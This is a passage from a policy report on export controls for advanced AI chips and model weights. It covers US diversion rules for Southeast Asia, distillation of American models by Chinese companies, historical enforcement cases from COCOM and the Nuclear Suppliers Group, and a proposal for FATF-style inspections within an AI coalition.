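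Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the United States says have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The first legal check now comes before the chips leave the supplier. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

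The bureau announced the rule on 16 November, one day after Singapore and nine other governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Singapore is also a founder of Pax Silica, yet it is on the list with Brazil and Indonesia, which helped to found China's WAICO. The United States evidently judged these countries by their role in the chip trade, regardless of which coalition they belonged to.

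That is a defensible way to assess risk, and much of the alleged diversion did go through the region. The exemption is harder to defend. Garekar describes a "two-tier operating environment" in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can import chips to Singapore without a licence, while local and other foreign operators cannot. Even a Singaporean company with excellent controls needs a licence. The United States can supervise its own companies more easily, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage over firms from a partner country.

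Singapore replied that it is a "trusted international business hub" and does not condone companies that use it to get around other countries' laws. It said it was discussing with American officials how to give Singapore companies "trusted access". Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its likely effects. Malaysia had begun checking whether imported chips had left the country. The United States needs these countries' cooperation to enforce the rule, and would probably get it more easily if countries could earn an exemption through good controls.

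### Stolen weights and copied answers

Chip smugglers have to move hardware, but a thief can copy a model's weights without the developer ever finding out. Because nothing is shipped, customs officers have nothing to notice, and researchers cannot estimate theft from trade data as they do for chips. Criminal law applies once someone discovers the theft. The November rule deleted the only American control-list entry for weights, along with its storage conditions. Prevention now depends mainly on developers' own security and any agreements they have with their governments.

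A rival can also learn from a model without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on answers or demonstrations from a strong "teacher" model. The student learns selected skills at a fraction of the cost of discovering them. Developers worldwide use the technique, often on their own models.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They could train on the examples repeatedly without going back to OpenAI. The researchers warned that relying too much on this method, called distillation,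 could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and had used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions. The advisory calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

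The advisory gives long lists of models but little public evidence for that last claim, and some of its dates are hard to follow. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of V3, but they do not specify any.

They also say that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was publicly available for three days in June 2026 and again from 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out in July, so Moonshot AI had about a month at most to collect the data and train on it. If the accusation is correct, distillation can pass on some skills very quickly. But the short period also suggests that Moonshot AI had built most of the model by other means, or from older data.

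Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when the US Commerce Department raised it at talks in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is a standard technique, but that does not address the complaint that companies disguised who they were and broke contracts to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, but breaking a company's terms is not in itself a crime or an export violation.

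The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The same American official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developments told Reuters that it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. The Reuters documents show that the practice is widespread, but they do not measure how much worse Chinese models would be without it. A better test would be whether Chinese progress slowed after American developers had blocked most of the traffic. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips.

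Distillation is difficult to detect because a developer sees only the requests that reach its own systems. The agencies say the Chinese companies spread their activity over several providers, so that nobody saw all of it. They recommend that developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they find, and call for information-sharing with allied nations. They also advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. This could spoil the training data, but if the suspicion is mistaken, an honest customer would get worse answers without warning.

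A coalition could help most by having developers in different member states report suspicious accounts to one another. The advisory does not require this, and allies have no common export rule that covers hosted access.

### Development outside the coalition

A country that cannot get a technology may develop its own. The coalition does not control the result, though it may control the tools and components needed to make it. China produces AI chips, mainly through Huawei, but not nearly enough. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028, even though Huawei plans much better products.

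Earlier forecasts of Chinese weakness have been wrong. In September 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although American controls were meant to hold Chinese manufacturers to much older technology. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes a pattern of underestimating China's ability to work around technical thresholds. The first American chip rule, for example, made too little allowance for what a developer can do with large numbers of weaker chips. Epoch AI's projection for 2028 depends on foreign memory staying out of China's reach, which depends on suppliers such as South Korea.

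### Foreign availability and the open-weight gap

Export-control officials use the term "foreign availability" when buyers can get an equivalent item from a source outside the controls. To meet the test in American regulations, the foreign item must be of comparable quality, buyers must actually be able to get it, and there must be enough of it to make the control ineffective.

Chips and model weights differ most in how much production limits their supply. A good Chinese chip does not defeat a chip control if factories can make only a few, but a single release of model weights can supply every user in the world. The foreign availability of models therefore depends almost entirely on their quality and on how long outsiders have to wait for models of that quality.

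In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI found a longer gap for cybersecurity in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026). If a coalition stopped only its own companies from publishing weights, it would keep Ergo off the internet, but the better Chinese model would still be available.

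These gaps are short compared with the time it takes to change a control list. Suppose that an open-weight equivalent of a new closed model appears after G months, and that a control aimed at the closed model takes T months to become law. The control is useful for:

G − T months

A Wassenaar proposal submitted in March reaches the plenary in December, nine months later. The United States applied the changes from the 2016 plenary the following August, about 17 months after proposals were due in March. If an equivalent model can be downloaded after three months, the general gap, it would have been available for 14 months before the control began. In cybersecurity, where the gap is longer, it would have been available for 10 or 11 months. The EU's procedure outside Wassenaar took just under six months in 2025, counting only from when member states gave notice. That is still too slow for the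 general gap, and in cybersecurity the control would begin at most a few weeks before an equivalent became available.

The comparison leaves out several things, most of which make controls look better. A list entry written in general terms covers each new model as soon as it exists, so the delay matters when members want to change the entry, not each time a company releases a model. The entry in the AI Diffusion Rule worked this way, and its exemption for weaker models adjusted automatically.

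Raschka compared publicly available models. Governments worry most about models like Mythos 5, which developers do not release to the general public, and the gap for those models may be longer. An average over many benchmarks also hides differences between subjects, as the cybersecurity figure shows. A coalition concerned about biological weapons would need to measure the gap in biology separately.

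Chip controls still limit what a buyer can do with freely downloaded model weights, because running a large model for thousands of users or agents at once takes many advanced chips.

Leakage partly determines the gap between American and Chinese models. If Chinese developers are close behind because they train on American models' answers, better detection could widen the gap, and a measurement taken in December 2026 would be a poor guide to what controls can achieve. If engineering explains most of their progress, better detection will have little effect on the gap.

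### Is a leaky control worth having?

Critics of the controls can point to smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's AI computing power, or more than half at the top of Epoch AI's range. The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from releasing models that nearly match American ones. Garekar reports that the November rule could also hurt Southeast Asia by ending a data-centre boom there.

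The effect of a control is the difference between what China has and what it would have if it could buy freely, so the amount that gets through is not enough to measure it. Nobody can observe what China would have bought. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. Chinese companies have the money and the demand to buy much more, so the controls probably explain much of that gap. Smuggled chips can also sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the same money buys fewer of them.

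American policy has also been inconsistent, which makes it harder to judge the controls by their results. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington research organisation IFP, estimated that the policy could permit exports of up to a million chips. That would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled through 2025, so partners asked to intercept small shipments may reasonably question why they should.

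On this evidence, chip controls leak badly but still work, because quantity matters and China cannot yet make enough chips of its own. Controls on models can achieve much less. They may preserve a lead of some months, but only if they are in force when the model is released.

The value of a few months' delay depends on how people use it. In cybersecurity, defenders with access to the closed model can find and fix flaws before attackers can download something similar. Six months is enough to fix a lot of software. But the benefit goes mostly to organisations with access to the model, and in the summer of 2026 the United States shut foreign defenders out of Mythos 5 for longer than American ones. A bank in Frankfurt without access would face the same attackers after six months, without having been able to use the model to prepare.

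## What can an informal group do when a member breaks its rules?

An informal group cannot fine a member or take it to court, and its other options depend on who broke the rules and how. If a company lies to its own government to get a licence, that government will usually punish the company once it finds out. If a government has an adequate law but fails to enforce it, other members need a way to find out and some means of pressing it to do better. The hardest case is a government that openly makes a sale the group's guidelines seem to forbid, because it claims to be in the right and can veto any ruling against it.

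### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known evasion of COCOM's rules began with a spy ring in the US Navy. According to Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, the spies warned Moscow that the Americans could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. A Soviet trading organisation then looked for Western machines that could make quieter propellers. A small Japanese firm with a Moscow office put the organisation in touch with Toshiba Machine, which was just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba.

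King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that Toshiba Machine agreed in 1981 to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could move along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls and propeller-design software. COCOM banned sales of milling machines with more than two axes to the Soviet bloc, so Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that its machines had two and were for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Engineers from Japan and Norway installed them in a shipyard there. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines, which it disguised as drilling machines.

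Accounts conflict on how the sales came to light. Japanese officials said that the Moscow manager of the small trading firm wrote to COCOM after demanding money for his silence in December 1985 and not getting it. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from clues. Japan reopened its investigation only in April 1987, after the United States urged it to, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987).

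By then it was too late to prosecute the main sales. Japanese law gave prosecutors three years to bring charges, so they could charge Toshiba Machine and two executives only over later deliveries of parts and software. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that a Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen, about $15,700, and suspended both executives' prison sentences. Norway's limit was two years, and it expired the day after the police finished their investigation.

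Administrative penalties hurt much more. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year. King's College London estimates that the ban cost the company more than $100 million in business. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary. Toshiba's chairman and chief executive both resigned, although the parent company said it had known nothing about the sales.

Both governments also changed their rules. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, hired more licensing staff, and extended the time limit for prosecution to five years. Norway proposed a ten-year limit. A company can hide a diverted chip or a copied file for at least as long as a house-sized machine, so an AI coalition could ask its members for long limitation periods from the start.

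The military damage is still uncertain. Estimates of what the sales cost the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion, and American officials contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the machines arrived. The case changed policy anyway, probably because the deception was so plain.

### When a government looks away

Toshiba Machine was one of several suppliers. Later in 1987, Norwegian police reported that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. West Germany's was the only government involved that answered Norway's requests for help. The police also found that officials in Norway's trade ministry had destroyed important documents about the sales.

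It can be hard to tell whether a government was deceived or lax. Wrubel cites Japanese press reports of a memo in which a trade ministry official explained to Toshiba how to get around COCOM's rules. If those reports were accurate, some of the people responsible for stopping the sale had helped with it.

COCOM had no inspectors and no penalties for governments that broke its rules. In 1976, the American company Cyril Bath wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then supported the sale because a French company already supplied similar machines. France had never asked for COCOM's approval of those sales. COCOM still refused the American request, since France would not admit to its own sales. Cyril Bath lost the order because it followed the procedure, and France faced no consequences for ignoring it.

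Wrubel writes that the United States had long overlooked its allies' evasions for fear of breaking up the committee. An AI coalition would be similarly tempted to overlook evasions by a member it needs for chips or minerals. Members also have to share information in both directions. Norway's complaint about unanswered requests resembles one from Singapore's home affairs ministry, which said in 2026 that American authorities had done little to help it investigate chip smuggling.

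### Two exceptions to a nuclear rule

Since 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has had a rule against nuclear exports to countries without full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all their nuclear activities. India and Pakistan have never accepted such safeguards. The United States asked the group for an exception for India and got it, but China supplied Pakistan without asking for one.

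Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the American proposal for India by consensus at a special meeting in Vienna in September 2008 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008, *NSG Public Statement*). *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) gives the reasons. India had agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear sites and let international inspectors into the civilian ones. It had also promised to follow the group's guidelines, keep enrichment technology from states that lacked it, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The waiver allowed members to supply the inspected sites. The text also noted India's energy needs, which India's foreign minister stressed too (Mukherjee, 2008, *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*).

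Opponents feared that the exception would reward a country that had built nuclear weapons outside the treaty. By the last day, the main dispute was whether the text should end all cooperation automatically if India tested another weapon. According to Pacific Forum (2019), Austria and Ireland were the last to hold out, reportedly with Chinese encouragement. The final text contains no automatic penalty, but if a member thinks circumstances require it, the others must meet and consult.

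China's sales to Pakistan rest on a different exception. The full-scope rule does not apply to agreements that a supplier made before it accepted the guidelines. When China joined the group in 2004, it already had contracts from 1990 and 2000 for two reactors at Chashma, in Pakistan. It later agreed to build a third and a fourth, and said that an earlier agreement covered them.

The Hindu reported that Indian and American officials and analysts disputed this because China had not mentioned the new reactors when it declared its existing commitments in 2004. Hibbs (2011) reports in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* that, according to people who were present, China said it did not intend to sell Pakistan any reactors beyond the first two. *China's Reactor Sale to Pakistan*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, argues that China probably would not have promised this, since it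 had spent years making sure that membership would not end its trade with Pakistan.

The guidelines do not define "agreements or contracts". IDSA points to a 1986 Chinese–Pakistani cooperation agreement, which has no end date and mentions power reactors only in general terms. According to the German government, China itself relied on an agreement from 2003. If a general promise to cooperate counts, the exception has almost no limit. A narrower reading, covering only contracts for particular reactors, seems more natural for a clause meant to let suppliers finish what they had started. But the group needs consensus to adopt either reading, so China can block both.

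Russia relied on an exception for safety emergencies to justify supplying fuel to India's Tarapur nuclear plant. Other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group replied that the exception covered only imminent hazards and called a special meeting. They could not settle the question, and Russia delivered the fuel.

The 45 other members did not agree on a response to China either. At their 2010 meeting, several asked for an explanation and got vague assurances. Hibbs said at the time that the United States "doesn't really have any options" because the guidelines are voluntary (The Washington Times, 2010). In defending the sales, CASS, a Pakistani research organisation, also stresses that the guidelines are voluntary.

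China has continued to supply reactors to Pakistan. Builders poured the first concrete for a fifth Chashma reactor in December 2024, in a project worth about $4.8 billion that Chinese credit largely finances, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Chashma 5 safeguards approved*. Dawn's *IAEA okays Pakistan’s application of safeguards at Chashma nuclear power plant* (2026) reports that the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency unanimously approved inspections of that reactor in March 2026. The vote does not settle whether China should have sold it.

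China's plan to sell Pakistan two more reactors came before the exception for India. Pakistani officials announced the agreement in April 2005, three months before the United States and India made their deal public. But the exception made China's sales harder to oppose, because Pakistan could ask for equal treatment and China had told the group in 2008 that it favoured "non-discrimination".

Both routes weakened the rule, but the American one did less damage to the group's procedure because every member had a chance to object and India made commitments in return. Hibbs and two colleagues proposed that the group set criteria that any country without full-scope safeguards could meet. This would replace favours with a common test, but other states would learn that they could stay outside the treaty and still buy reactors.

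An AI coalition can avoid part of this dispute when it admits a member. It could require a dated list of existing contracts, say when each one ends, and treat anything not on the list as a new sale.

### Four ways to apply pressure

Informal groups have four main tools against a member that breaks the rules, and each has its own cost.

| Tool | Works best against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure in private meetings | A government that lacks staff or did not know | Slow; a large supplier can ignore it |
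| Published findings | A government that does not enforce its law | Honest companies in that country lose business too |
| Withheld licence exceptions | A government that has dropped a common control | The other members' exporters need more licences and may lose sales |
| One member's law applied abroad | A company that needs that member's market or parts | Allies resent it and may retaliate |

Peer pressure worked on Japan and Norway because both governments were embarrassed and depended on American protection. It failed on China, which was neither embarrassed nor dependent on that protection. A government can withhold a licence exception without a vote, but the threat is weak if the exception is worth little, as the American one seems to be.

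### The reach of American law

Congress wanted a stronger response to the Toshiba case than Japan and Norway had given. It passed a law requiring the president to impose two to five years of sanctions on foreign companies that broke another COCOM member's export controls and thereby gave the Soviet bloc a substantial advantage in certain military technologies (U.S. Code, *Multilateral export control violations*). The machines and their controls were not American and had not been sold in the United States, but American law could still penalize the companies because they wanted to sell there.

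The Reagan administration had argued against mandatory sanctions, warning in position papers that they would expose the United States to retaliation and make allies less willing to improve their own controls. American companies also lobbied against a ban on Toshiba's goods, since many used its parts. Apple, for instance, depended on Toshiba for a printer.

The final sanctions were narrower than some in Congress had wanted. The White House's *Executive Order 12661* (1988) barred federal agencies from buying from Toshiba, Kongsberg or the two subsidiaries for three years. Its import ban covered only the subsidiaries, one of which Norway had already closed. The order named none of the French, British, Italian or West German firms in the Norwegian police report, so allies could reasonably ask whether Washington was punishing the most famous offender rather than the worst ones.

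The allies already resented American rules on re-exports. According to Wrubel, the United States was the only COCOM member that required foreign companies to get its permission before reselling goods of American origin. Western Europeans called this "technological imperialism". They also suspected that slow American decisions on their requests gave American competitors an advantage.

No member other than the United States could have done as much, however. COCOM itself had no power to punish Toshiba, and without American pressure Japan might not have reopened the case. The United States has similar leverage over AI chips, because most advanced ones depend on American technology. Its November 2026 rule on rented computing power applies to suppliers anywhere in the world, and no coalition could have adopted anything like it so quickly.

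The resentment is more serious when allies doubt the purpose of the rule. SIPRI notes that the current administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. An ally that loses sales because of an American rule will find the rule harder to accept if Washington may later trade it away. In March 2025 the Commerce Department also reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would have the United States work with partners to apply American restrictions to their exports of chipmaking equipment. Some American observers think this will fail unless Washington returns to serious negotiations.

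The United States can also depart from what its partners expect. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for selling powerful chips to China, and no partner could accuse it of breaking a guideline because the allies had never agreed on one. A shared written rule would limit the strongest member a little, which may be why none exists.

### How the Financial Action Task Force enforces its rules

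The strongest evidence that an informal group can enforce its rules comes from banking. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and the FATF's remit later expanded to include the financing of terrorism and of weapons programmes. It has no treaty and cannot impose fines, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations, either as members or through regional bodies.

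The FATF starts with a mutual evaluation, in which officials from other countries examine one country's system. They read its laws and statistics, then visit for about two weeks to question regulators, prosecutors and banks. They grade the laws against each recommendation and also grade 11 practical outcomes, such as whether courts convict money launderers and confiscate their profits. Members debate the draft report before the FATF publishes it.

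A country with poor results normally has a year to improve. If it falls short, the FATF can put it on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. A country on this list has committed to fix specific faults within agreed deadlines (FATF, 2026). The FATF reviews progress three times a year and sends inspectors back before removing a country from the list.

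The FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024. Monaco had substantially completed its action plan by mid-October 2026, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026), and the FATF removed it from the list on 30 October, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. At the same meeting, the FATF warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

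Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on a separate black list of countries against which the FATF asks others to act. The FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea but only closer checks for Myanmar, according to a notice from the US Treasury's financial crime agency carried in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). In the notice, the agency also tells American banks to consider the FATF's view when they review their own policies. The penalty therefore comes from banks and national regulators, who treat customers in listed countries as riskier.

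The FATF has grey-listed its own members, including Türkiye from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. In February 2023 it also suspended Russia's membership, which Wassenaar has never managed to do.

### Does listing work, and who pays?

Listing clearly changes laws, but it changes practice less. The political scientist Julia Morse found in a 2019 study of the FATF's lists that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing, and that pressure from banks and investors was an important reason. In its own 2022 review, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012, but that most did much worse at producing results. Some governments evidently learn to satisfy the FATF's assessors on paper without achieving much in practice.

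The economic cost of grey-listing can be large. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that it reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. A 2016 study by Matthew Collin and colleagues used records of international payments and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer of them. These are averages, and researchers cannot perfectly separate the effect of listing from the other troubles countries often have when the FATF lists them. But both studies found declines, and the second suggests that ordinary businesses and families suffer for their government's failures.

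Poorer states bear much of this. In June, seven of the 22 countries and territories listed in the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), including Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen, were among the UN's least developed countries, and none belonged to the G7. Weak states tend to have weak controls, but far more dirty money passes through London and New York than through Port-au-Prince. In 2024 the FATF responded to this criticism by deciding that it would normally review the least developed countries only if they posed a significant risk, and would give them two years instead of one to improve.

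The method also works less well against governments with little to lose. Iran and North Korea have been on the black list for more than a decade. The FATF has also been gentler with its most powerful member. In its 2016 evaluation, it gave the United States the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies. In 2021 Congress passed a law to correct this, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in 2025, and the FATF has never put the United States on a list.

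The FATF can enforce its rules even though it is an informal group, because it inspects its members and publishes what it finds, and because thousands of banks have their own reasons to act on the results. The export-control regimes lack both the published inspections and outside firms with reasons to act on them.

### What could inspectors of AI check?

An AI coalition could copy the FATF's method by having officials from several members evaluate how well each country controls advanced chips and models. The table lists four things they might inspect.

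| Subject | What inspectors could check now | What they would probably not get |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing records | Numbers of chip licences granted and refused; visits to buyers after delivery | Buyers' names; intelligence behind a refusal |
| Data-centre customers | Chips on site against import records; customers' owners in company registers | Military and intelligence customers; commercial contracts |
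| Security of model weights | Guards, staff access, and limits on outgoing data, if the developer agrees | Network plans and known weaknesses |
| Evaluation reports | Whether an institute followed the testing network's guide; repeat tests on open-weight models | Classified cyber tests; data on biological weapons; full access to closed models |

Data centres are the best place to start because inspectors can count the chips in them. A count can reveal that some are missing, as Nvidia's did at Megaspeed's sites. Operators' records of their customers should also improve, because the US rule of November 2026 requires many operators to find out who owns the companies that rent from them.

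Governments can easily produce licensing records, but these now cover only chips, since no member requires a general licence for exporting model weights. The security of weights is the hardest to verify. Inspectors can confirm that a building has guards and that its network limits outgoing data, but they can't confirm that nobody has already copied the weights. They would also need an agreed standard, because no government currently requires the detailed storage conditions in the repealed AI Diffusion Rule.

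The FATF publishes its evaluations in full. An AI group could not, because a detailed report on how a laboratory protects its model weights would help thieves. It could instead publish a grade for each subject, and its inspectors could share their reasons only with the country concerned. Outsiders would then have to trust the grades, which is a drawback, but a smaller one if the inspectors came from several countries with different interests.

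Chip suppliers and cloud companies would have to impose the penalty, as banks do when they apply the FATF's lists. They could demand more documents from customers in a poorly graded country, while governments withheld licence exceptions. Most of these companies are American, so the group would still rely on the United States, but Washington would no longer choose the targets alone, as it did in November 2026 when it decided that Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries had a high risk of diversion. After a joint evaluation, Singapore would learn which faults to correct and when inspectors would return.

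The group could avoid repeating the FATF's mistake with poorer states by evaluating only countries that host large data centres or handle much of the chip trade, which would include Malaysia but not Haiti. Countries that perform poorly because they lack staff should get training before they receive a public grade.

The United States is the larger obstacle. It has kept its framework for reviewing models secret and its cyber tests classified, and in September 2026 it tried to delay even British testing. It would probably resist letting foreign officials inspect its licensing files or its developers' security. China would also refuse if invited. But a group that inspected Singapore and not the United States would leave out the country with most of the leading developers and most of the computing power.
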